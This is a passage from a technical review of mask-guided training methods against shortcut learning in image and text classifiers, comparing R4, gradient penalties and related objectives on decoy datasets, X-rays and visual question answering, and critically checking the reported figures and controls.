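The objective penalises the *size* of the masked gradient, but the formulas for all three approximations measure its *change*, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖. For f = 5s + x, where s is the masked feature, the size is 5 everywhere and the change is 0. A penalty on change alone would therefore allow a network to rely on a masked feature to any degree, as long as the dependence is linear.

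That would be enough to exploit the corner patch in Decoy-MNIST. If each digit's score is a linear function of the patch's shade, ten lines with suitable slopes can each be the highest over a different range of shades. The network could then identify the digit from the patch while the gradients of its scores stay constant.

The appendix describes the implementation only for text, where the penalty uses the gradient's size. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so the program takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each suspect word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Rand-R4 swaps suspect words for others on a list several times and penalises the largest gradient it finds for each entry. Adv-R4 goes through the suspect words in order and replaces each with the word on the list that gives the largest gradient.

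For images, there is some indirect evidence. Cert-R4 did very well on Decoy-MNIST, which would be surprising if training had let the network depend linearly on the square. Ghitu and colleagues also say they want to minimise the 2017 penalty and the fragility together. Adding the two would work, because the slope at any point in the range can't exceed the slope at the training point plus the largest change in slope.

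### Accuracy on six datasets

Ghitu and colleagues made two new datasets. Decoy-DERM adds a small coloured patch to photographs of skin lesions, and the patch's colour indicates the label only in training. In Decoy-IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, every positive training review begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Each test review has one of the two words, chosen at random, inserted at a random position.

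The table gives worst-group accuracy with the standard deviation over runs, except for Salient ImageNet, where it gives relative core sensitivity (RCS). The smoothed penalty is the 2017 penalty applied to a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST, corner patch | Decoy-DERM | Decoy-IMDB | ISIC | Plants | Salient ImageNet, RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.4% ± 1.7 | 48.4% ± 0.0 | 0.1% ± 0.0 | 51.7% ± 3.1 | 52.5% ± 10.0 | 0.485 |
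| Gradient penalty | 85.4% ± 5.9 | 68.3% ± 8.8 | 64.7% ± 19.7 | 63.0% ± 4.1 | 64.8% ± 20.6 | 0.516 |
| Smoothed penalty | 85.3% ± 1.9 | 70.8% ± 7.1 | 68.6% ± 25.3 | 64.6% ± 10.5 | 61.9% ± 24.5 | 0.534 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7% ± 4.2 | 67.5% ± 9.6 | – | 69.6% ± 11.7 | 72.4% ± 21.2 | – |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 88.1% ± 1.9 | 70.1% ± 5.6 | – | 70.9% ± 2.1 | 76.0% ± 5.1 | – |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% ± 1.4 | 69.5% ± 0.4 | 74.0% ± 5.4 | 78.2% ± 4.5 | 66.5% ± 29.2 | 0.624 |
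| Adv-R4 | 89.5% ± 1.2 | 70.5% ± 1.3 | 83.0% ± 12.3 | 66.7% ± 1.9 | 79.2% ± 5.7 | 0.685 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% ± 0.4 | 78.1% ± 4.9 | – | 71.5% ± 9.2 | 82.3% ± 1.1 | – |

The best version of R4 beat the best earlier method on every dataset, by 6 to 14 points of worst-group accuracy. This comparison slightly favors R4 because it picks the best of three versions after the results are in. Cert-R4 did best on Decoy-MNIST, Decoy-DERM and the plant dataset, Rand-R4 on ISIC, and Adv-R4 on the two datasets with large networks.

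The Decoy-MNIST result is the most reliable, because the gap between Cert-R4 and every other method is much larger than the spread between runs. On ISIC, Cert-R4 and IBP-Ex combined with the gradient penalty are less than a point apart, while Cert-R4's results varied by 9 points. Rand-R4 did best there despite having the crudest estimate of the maximum, so its advantage didn't come from a tighter guarantee. On the plants, the same method varied by 29 points.

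Cert-R4 made between 2% (on ISIC) and 56% (on Decoy-MNIST) fewer worst-group errors than IBP-Ex combined with the gradient penalty. The abstract claims a consistent 20% reduction in mistakes.

On Salient ImageNet, Adv-R4 raised RCS from 0.485 to 0.685 and matched plain training's accuracy of 99.1%, while the gradient penalty lowered accuracy to 95.5%. The evidence is thin, however. All the accuracies in the paper's Salient ImageNet column are multiples of 1/112, which suggests that the test set had about 112 images and that the two best networks each made one mistake. The paper also reports no spread for this dataset.

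The comparison also omits PGD-Ex. Heo and colleagues reported an RCS of 0.650 for PGD-Ex with a gradient penalty on their own six-class subset, so Adv-R4's lead over the strongest earlier result may be much smaller than it appears in the table. Ghitu and colleagues also did not test the half-image version of Decoy-MNIST, where combining methods had made the greatest difference.

### Missing and faulty masks

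People have to draw or check the masks, so a method that needs fewer of them takes less work to use. On Decoy-MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues kept all the training images but removed more and more of the masks. The gradient penalty and IBP-Ex soon lost accuracy. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 held up better, and Cert-R4 was unaffected until no masks were left. They conclude that R4 can work with masks on only 20% of the training images.

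However, they also cut weight decay in proportion to the masks. They reasonably wanted to prevent weight decay from hiding the effect of losing masks. But, as the previous section noted, removing masks made hardly any difference when weight decay stayed the same. The earlier methods may therefore have lost accuracy in the main experiment because their weight decay was reduced. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this dataset, so the reduction could not have affected it.

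Cert-R4 collapsed without masks, which shows that its benefit came from them. On Decoy-DERM, most methods lost a little accuracy as the number of masks fell, even with weight decay unchanged.

When Ghitu and colleagues removed images and masks together, keeping the proportion of masked images fixed, Cert-R4 lost less than 10% of its accuracy on either dataset.

They then damaged the masks in four ways:

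| Damage | Effect on R4 |
|---|---|
| Enlarging the mask | The most harmful, since it also penalises core features |
| Shifting it slightly | Harmful, especially on Decoy-DERM, where the masks are large |
| Moving it far away | Harmful, especially on Decoy-DERM |
| Shrinking it | Very little |

Surprisingly, shrinking the masks did no harm. Every pixel in the Decoy-MNIST square has the same shade, so one unmasked pixel would be enough to identify the digit. Perhaps intact masks on other images covered the pixels that the shrunken ones missed.

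The gradient penalty and IBP-Ex lost accuracy at nearly the same rate for every type of mask error. Both did worse than Cert-R4 when masks were too small or in the wrong place, and slightly better when masks were too large. Ghitu and colleagues attribute this similarity across error types to the earlier methods' dependence on weight decay, and advise practitioners to prioritise mask quality over quantity. For Cert-R4, the results also favour making a mask too small rather than too large when its correct boundary is uncertain.

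### Does suppressing masked features encourage core learning?

R4 does not constrain the gradients on core features. The hope is that a network will use those features once it can't use the masked ones, and Ghitu and colleagues test this by comparing fragility in the two regions. Figures in the appendix confirm that the published ratio is masked fragility divided by core fragility. For plain training on Decoy-MNIST, these are 497.44 and 332.3, which gives the published ratio of 1.497.

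The table below gives the ratio, with masked fragility in brackets. Low values of both are supposed to be good.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | ISIC | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.497 (497) | 0.851 (6,742) | 0.933 (0.42) | 0.909 (4,011) |
| Gradient penalty | 0.565 (4.4) | 0.992 (5,763) | 0.835 (0.0017) | 0.970 (4,520) |
| Smoothed penalty | 0.570 (4.3) | 0.995 (3,906) | 0.879 (1.0) | 1.023 (2,082) |
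| IBP-Ex | 0.645 (5.6) | 0.802 (2,979) | 0.929 (1.8) | 0.971 (4,742) |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 0.536 (3.4) | 0.785 (2,892) | 0.941 (2.9) | 0.904 (1,105) |
| Rand-R4 | 0.339 (2.1) | 0.997 (3,790) | 0.869 (1.4) | 0.984 (1,286) |
| Adv-R4 | 0.321 (2.0) | 0.985 (3,505) | 0.889 (0.40) | 0.733 (1,788) |
| Cert-R4 | 0.024 (0.93) | 0.003 (1.3) | 0.842 (0.90) | 0.914 (89) |

Ghitu and colleagues describe Cert-R4 as 14 times better than the best earlier method on Decoy-MNIST and 276 times better on Decoy-DERM. The Decoy-DERM figure is about right, since the appendix gives 275, but the Decoy-MNIST figure should be about 23. Comparing Cert-R4 with Rand-R4, one of their own methods, gives 14.

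They conclude that Cert-R4 discourages reliance on masked features while encouraging the network to learn from the core. The evidence is strongest on the two decoy datasets, the setting they designed the measure for, where Cert-R4 has by far the lowest ratio, the lowest masked fragility and the highest worst-group accuracy. On ISIC, the gradient penalty has the lowest ratio, but they argue from its tiny masked fragility that the network has become insensitive to everything.

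### Comparing the ratio with accuracy

If a low ratio shows that a network has learned the core features, methods with lower ratios should generally have higher worst-group accuracy. A rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings of the methods agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is the calculation for ISIC, with 1 as the best rank in each column.

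| Training | Rank by ratio | Rank by accuracy | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| Cert-R4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rand-R4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoothed penalty | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Adv-R4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| IBP-Ex | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Plain | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 8 | 3 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 74. For n methods, the correlation is

1 − 6 × 74 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 444/504 = 0.12

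The next table gives the same calculation for all four datasets, once with the ratio and once with masked fragility. These correlations are calculated here from the published tables; Ghitu and colleagues don't report them.

| Dataset | Low ratio and high accuracy | Low masked fragility and high accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Decoy-DERM | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| ISIC | 0.12 | −0.60 |
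| Plants | 0.45 | 0.60 |

On Decoy-MNIST, the ratio ranks all eight methods correctly. On the other datasets, it does little better than chance. Even the correlation of 0.12 on Decoy-DERM depends on Cert-R4, which ranks first by both measures. Without Cert-R4, the correlation is −0.32.

Eight methods are too few to prove much. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation beyond 0.74 in either direction would still occur about one time in twenty, and only the Decoy-MNIST correlations are that strong. The accuracies on ISIC and the plant dataset also vary so much that another set of runs could easily change the order. The low correlations on those two datasets therefore give no support for using the ratio to choose between networks there, though they don't show that it is useless. Decoy-MNIST, the only dataset that does support this use, has the simplest shortcut and the smallest network.

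### Why a low ratio can mislead

A network that is linear in a masked feature has a masked fragility of zero however heavily it relies on that feature, as in the earlier example 5s + x². The ratio can also wrongly penalize a function that relies mainly on the core feature. For f = 5x + 0.1s², the core slope is always 5 and the masked slope at s = 0.5 is 0.1, so the function is 50 times as sensitive to the core feature at that point. But its core fragility is zero, so the ratio is infinite, the worst possible value.

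Wicker and colleagues showed the link with linearity by training networks to have low fragility on two interlocking crescents of points, which no straight line can separate. As they widened the range over which the gradient had to stay constant, the boundary between the classes became straighter, until the network was a linear classifier that had very stable gradients and still used its inputs.

Low fragility also did not guarantee accuracy in one of Ghitu and colleagues' experiments. They varied the number of layers in the Decoy-MNIST and Decoy-DERM networks and retrained them. Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy dropped sharply whenever the network differed from the one they had tuned, while its masked fragility stayed close to zero. They suggest that low fragility may trade off against accuracy, and that relaxing the limit during training might help.

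High core fragility is equally hard to interpret. On Decoy-MNIST, Cert-R4's core fragility was 39.4, compared with 6 to 9 for the other guided networks. This difference accounts for more of its lead in the ratio than its lower masked fragility does. The network may have learned more from the digits, but the high value could also come from the lack of weight decay on this dataset, since weight decay makes a network smoother everywhere. The network from plain training, which also used no weight decay, had a core fragility of 332, yet its predictions mostly followed the decoy.

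The fragility figures are also only upper bounds from interval propagation, which can be as loose for slopes as for outputs. For example, the difference between two identical ReLU(s) units always has a slope of zero, but interval propagation gives a range of −1 to 1 when s can be positive or negative.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measured this looseness for output ranges by dividing the width of the narrowest correct range by the width that interval propagation gives. On small photographs, this ratio was between 0.001 and 0.007 for adversarially trained networks, so their ranges were at least 140 times too wide. For networks trained with interval propagation, it was between 0.80 and 0.98. Ranges of slopes may behave differently, but if training affects them similarly, part of Cert-R4's large lead on Decoy-DERM comes from tighter limits rather than more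 stable gradients.

Loose intervals could also explain why the ratio worked only on Decoy-MNIST. That network has a single hidden layer, whereas the networks for ISIC, Decoy-DERM and the plants have five to seven layers in total. The same study found that intervals become exponentially looser with depth in networks with random starting weights. On the three deeper networks, almost all the ratios lie between 0.7 and 1.02, which could happen if excess width in both regions hid any real difference. Ghitu and colleagues attribute Cert-R4's limited gains on the plants to loose intervals and large masks.

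Cert-R4 also has an advantage because its training directly reduces the kind of interval used to score it. A good score then mostly confirms that training met its objective, as with a penalty on masked sensitivity. This objection is weaker for the rest of the Decoy-MNIST results, because the other seven methods are still in the right order without Cert-R4.

The gradient penalty on ISIC shows what can go wrong when fragility falls in both regions. Masked fragility was 0.00167 and core fragility 0.002, each hundreds of times lower than after plain training, while average accuracy over the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues are probably right that the model had mostly stopped responding to its input, although low fragility alone can't distinguish that from a linear response. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?* reports more generally that methods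 which suppress spurious features sometimes suppress causal ones too. The ratio of masked to core fragility, 0.835, may not be the lowest. If it was calculated from a core fragility rounded to 0.002, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.1, so the gradient penalty could rank anywhere from first to last.

Fragility is more useful when added to masked sensitivity than when divided by core fragility. If κ_m is the norm of the interval widths, then the masked slope anywhere in the range is at most

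‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖ + κ_m

and multiplying this by ε limits how far a masked change of that length can move the output. With a masked sensitivity of 0.01, a κ_m of 0.02 and an ε of 0.5, the output can't move by more than 0.015. This limit also covers the linear network that fragility alone would miss, because its large slope appears in the first term. Ghitu and colleagues report fragility without the corresponding masked sensitivities, so their tables don't allow this calculation for any of the eight methods.

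## Controlled comparisons of what guidance changes

A gradient penalty shrinks masked gradients directly, so evidence that a network has stopped using a shortcut has to come from its behaviour. Even if its behaviour has improved, the masks may not be the reason. A penalty can also smooth the whole network, which could help regardless of where the masks are.

Guidance is training that uses masks to steer what a network relies on. Rao and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers typically judged guidance by accuracy or by how well attribution maps overlapped with object outlines. Dembinsky and colleagues measured both in the same networks and also tested which part of the image the networks relied on.

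### Three shortcuts and four objectives

Dembinsky and colleagues pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs, varying each item's size, angle and position. The network has to name the clothing. In 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, a shortcut also indicates the class. The shortcut is a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. There are two test sets of 5,000 images. One keeps the training correlation, and in the other the shortcut is random, so it matches the class only 10% of the time.

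They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer that had already trained on ImageNet. The mask covers everything except the clothing. Each of four objectives adds one term to the prediction error:

| Objective | What the extra term encourages |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right answer when only the clothing is visible, on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all classes when a disc hides the clothing |
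| Invariance | A small share of attribution on masked pixels |
| Alignment | An attribution map that resembles the outline of the clothing |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the training images, while Invariance and Alignment act on attribution maps, here absolute input gradients. Invariance closely resembles the 2017 gradient penalty, but it penalises the masked share of the gradient instead of its size.

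### Better maps, similar accuracy

Networks trained the standard way relied on the shortcuts. As the shortcuts became more strongly correlated with the labels in the training data, accuracy fell on the test set with random shortcuts, most steeply for patches and tints.

Invariance and Alignment raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but raised the attribution share less. Uncertainty rarely improved accuracy.

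Sufficiency helped most against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, where the mask could isolate the shortcut. It was less reliable against tints, because removing everything around the clothing leaves its tint intact. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive against tints, though their gains were still small.

Even these accuracy gains may be overstated. According to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths for each objective and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts, the same set used to measure the published gains. An appendix instead says they tuned on the validation set. Tuning on the test set requires knowing the shift in advance, and choosing the best of five results also makes chance variation look like improvement. If an objective had no effect and its results varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the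 best of five would still appear 1.2 points better on average. This favours all four objectives, so it doesn't explain Sufficiency's lead, but it makes 1.6 points look very small.

The 14-point gain in attribution share needs similar caution because it depended on the type of map, as in the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients improved together, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter parts of the image and record the output, improved less consistently. The gradient maps also come from a single class score, so a shift shared by every class score could affect them.

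### Which part of the image the networks use

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance with foreground preference (Φ), which compares accuracy on the clothing alone with accuracy on the shortcut alone. Plainly trained ResNet18s were more accurate with only the patch than with only the clothing at all three correlation strengths. With backgrounds and tints, they relied mostly on the clothing at the lowest strength but shifted toward the shortcut at the highest.

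Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, again for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and Alignment produced smaller, less regular shifts. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy when only the shortcut was present, but often also lowered it when only the clothing was present.

Sufficiency trains on images made in the same way as the clothing-only test images, which show the item on the dataset's average background. Its higher accuracy on this test could therefore reflect familiarity with such images as well as greater reliance on clothing in ordinary images. Familiarity doesn't explain the accuracy gain with random shortcuts, because those images are complete.

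### Maps that change more than the network

A map is *faithful* if it ranks pixels by their real effect on the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this by replacing pixels with an average value, 5% at a time. They did so once from the highest-scoring pixels down and once from the lowest-scoring up. Let Mᵢ be 1 if the original prediction survives step i of the first sequence and 0 if it doesn't, and let Lᵢ be the same for the second. For n steps, the score is

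DDS = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Removing the pixels that matter should change the prediction quickly, so a faithful map has low M and high L. The cubed weight makes early steps count most. With 20 steps, it falls from 1 at the first to 0.125 at the eleventh.

Faithfulness didn't improve when behaviour did. With backgrounds at 95% correlation, the Sufficiency objective improved accuracy and foreground preference, but the faithfulness score fell for all six kinds of map. Combining all four objectives against the patch at 95% correlation improved accuracy, reliance and attribution share, but faithfulness fell again.

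They suggest that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour. Before guidance, a map that highlighted the patch could score very well for faithfulness, because the network used the patch. A faithful map can therefore show reliance on the wrong feature, and after guidance a low masked share can overstate how much the network has changed.

The transformer results supported the same broad conclusions about accuracy, reliance and attribution share. The transformer's accuracy had less room to improve, and guidance more often made its maps more faithful.

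### Chest X-rays

Earlier work on medical images had found a similar mismatch. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected networks with better maps to generalise better, and a synthetic test supported this. Networks had to tell images with one cross from images with two, while a small box in a bottom corner indicated the correct class in training and the wrong class afterwards. Across training runs, networks whose maps matched the crosses more closely tended to be more accurate.

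The pattern did not hold on X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90% of the positive cases came from one collection, and at test time 90% came from the other. The mask covered the edges of the image, where the collections differed visibly. The other task was to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam through the body, and boxes around the affected areas marked the core.

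The table gives averages over ten runs. Overlap is the area shared by the core and an equal number of the highest-gradient pixels, divided by the total area the two sets cover.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Masked pixels shuffled | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 |
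| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 |

ActDiff penalises differences between a network's internal activations for an image and for a copy with its masked pixels shuffled. The adversarial method trains the activations so that a second network can't tell the two versions apart. GradMask penalises the masked gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

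On pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, though its overlap worsened slightly. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. On the heart task, training on shuffled images gave the highest average AUC without improving the maps. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular region. For example, two hospitals' images could differ in contrast everywhere, and masking the edges would not remove that difference.

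The 2017 penalty did badly, but its overlap barely differed from that of plain training, so we can't conclude much from this result about penalties that work as intended. The penalty may have been too weak. Viviano and colleagues searched for weights between 0.0001 and 10, whereas Ross and colleagues usually used 1,000, although the scales aren't directly comparable across networks.

The validation images had the reversed correlation too, so these settings also benefited from advance knowledge of the shift. When neither training nor test images contained the shortcut, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia. The researchers also caution that they tested small datasets with large shifts.

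### What a random-mask control shows

If guidance improves accuracy under shift, researchers can repeat the training with masks in random places to test whether the gain depends on what people marked. If the gain remains, something else about the training produced it.

A linear model, f = Σ wᵢxᵢ, shows how that can happen. Its input gradient is the same for every image, so if a share qᵢ of the images mask input i, the average gradient penalty is

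λ Σ qᵢ wᵢ²

If the decoy never moves, correct masks give q = 1 for the decoy's inputs and q = 0 for all others, so the penalty shrinks only the decoy's weights. Random masks that each cover half the image give q = 0.5 for every input. The penalty is then 0.5λ Σ wᵢ², which is ordinary weight decay and may weaken a shortcut by itself.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020), Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan ran this control on visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about photographs. Their main dataset, VQA-CPv2, pairs answers with question types at different frequencies in training and test, so a network that guesses from the question alone does badly. They studied two methods, HINT and SCR, that use human judgements of which image regions matter. HINT trains the network so that its gradients rank the regions in the same order as people do.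 SCR penalises the network when the right answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one.

| Regions marked as important | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Those people chose | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Those people considered irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
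| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

Guidance added 8 or 9 points regardless of which regions it pointed to. For each method, the different versions also got the same questions right or wrong about 90% of the time or more.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to lower training accuracy, which made the networks forget which answers were common in training. To check this, they removed the guidance towards image regions and added a loss term that pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, this term gave 48.9% test accuracy. On VQAv2, where common answers stay common, guidance from human judgements lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

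The human judgements had some effect on the gradients. Networks trained with them based correct answers on a relevant region more often than networks trained with random judgements, but still for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. An answer counted as based on a relevant region if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three that people considered most relevant.

Human judgements could still help. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these networks receive features from an object detector, and those features often miss the relevant content, so training directs the network to information that isn't there. They report that the methods can be much more effective once the test conditions correct for this.

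### When agreement with people predicts accuracy

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), the source of Dembinsky and colleagues' four objectives, was partly a response to the random-mask result. It combined all four objectives and repeated the training with random masks. The table shows accuracy on three question-answering datasets whose answer frequencies changed at test time.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
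|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden, no human masks | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, human masks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random masks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

The human masks clearly mattered here, since random masks left the network worse than plain training did on all three datasets. But some parts of VisFIS depended on them more than others. On CLEVR-XAI, whose computer-generated scenes come with exact masks, Sufficiency alone added 4.1 points. Training on images with randomly chosen regions hidden, which needs no human input, added 2.3 points.

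In VisFIS, alignment was the best single objective on CLEVR-XAI, adding 4.8 points, and all four objectives together added 7.0. Dembinsky and colleagues found neither that alignment was the best single objective nor that combining objectives worked better. The results may differ partly because the inputs in VisFIS are descriptions of whole detected objects instead of pixels, which makes pointing the gradient at the right input a much coarser task. Dembinsky and colleagues also tuned each objective separately before combining them, which may have put the combination at a disadvantage.

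Ying and colleagues then asked when agreement with human masks goes with correct answers. Across whole networks, the correlation between average agreement and accuracy was only 0.14, with an uncertainty of 0.19. Across 4 million individual predictions, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy when the map was unfaithful. For the most faithful maps, however, predictions were right about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. This association may not be causal, because easy questions could produce both a sensible map and a right answer.

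Tests of reliance didn't predict accuracy under shift well either. Ying and colleagues measured each network's accuracy with only the important regions visible, its confidence with only unimportant ones, and how often its answer stayed the same when unimportant regions changed. Ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy under shift, and adding the three reliance measures didn't improve the correlation (0.85). That is a serious problem for forecasting performance on new data from a single number. But this shift mainly changes which answers are common for each type of question, so it doesn't directly penalise a network for looking at the wrong part of the image.

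### Results that lack the control

Friedrich and colleagues ran the clearest control for the input-gradient penalty. They tested it with arbitrary masks and showed that general smoothing explains little of the penalty's success on Decoy-MNIST. Ghitu and colleagues ran a similar control in which they moved the masks far from the decoy, and this reduced R4's accuracy.

Many other results in favour of guidance compare it only with plain training. They include Ross and colleagues' original experiments, the test on a million photographs in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, and Heo and colleagues' main results on four datasets. Without a random-mask control, the benefit of marking the right pixels can't be separated from the benefits of smoothing, noise and extra tuning. This control would be most useful for the plant and skin-lesion results, because their masks are large or inexact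 and their accuracies vary widely between runs.

Dembinsky and colleagues also did not train with deliberately uninformative masks, leaving that to future work. Their results give some indirect evidence that the masks mattered, since Sufficiency worked best on the shortcuts its masks could remove. The lack of gain on images without a shortcut is weaker evidence, because the general regularisation in VQA also helped only under shift.

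### Removing one shortcut of several

Real images often contain more than one shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the background and an object beside the car each match the type of car in 95% of training images. None of the methods tested use masks, but some rebalance the training data using labels for one or both shortcuts. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls with one method, GroupDRO, when each shortcut is misleading.

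| Shortcuts labelled | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

On UrbanCars, dealing with one shortcut more than doubled the damage done by the other. Three other methods that used labels showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues also report this pattern on ImageNet, but many of the increases there are below 10%, so the UrbanCars results are stronger evidence.

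They interpret the wider gap as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on a linear model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. Suppose the car itself contributes 2, the background 3 and the object 2. When only the background misleads, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the prediction is right. If training removes the object's influence, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the prediction is wrong. The model relies on the background exactly as much as before, but the object no longer offsets it.

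In this example, accuracy on those images would collapse even though the gradient with respect to the background wouldn't change. A drop in a group's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model has come to rely more on another shortcut, and an unchanged gradient doesn't rule out such a drop.

When both shortcuts mislead, the total rises from 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy for particular groups. The UrbanCars table fits this, since accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead improved in every row. Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark misled, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Varying both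 shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Masks could in principle avoid the problem. Ghitu and colleagues stress that masks let people specify irrelevant features explicitly, and a mask over every shortcut would leave the model no shortcut to rely on. On this view, the problem comes from incomplete masks rather than from guidance itself. The UrbanCars results with both shortcuts labelled support this, although those methods didn't use masks.

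But people can draw complete masks only if they know every shortcut. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Someone drawing masks before that discovery might well have missed the watermark.

### Masks over words

There is much less controlled evidence from language models. The clearest result for word masks is the Decoy-IMDB experiment by Ghitu and colleagues. Average accuracy was 50.0% after plain training, 71.4% with the gradient penalty and 86.8% with Adv-R4 when the planted names were no longer informative. The mask is perfect because the shortcut is a single known word, but masks would rarely be perfect in ordinary text. The comparison also doesn't include a penalty on randomly chosen words.

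Alavi tested a related approach, without masks, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model was trained on data that included rewritten sentences and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on superficial cues. Accuracy rose from 59.0% with plain training to 64.7% with all 12 kinds of rewriting, and to 62.8% and 62.4% with two procedures for selecting the most relevant kinds. Targeting particular features was no better than varying many at once, so this gain can't be credited to identifying the right shortcut.
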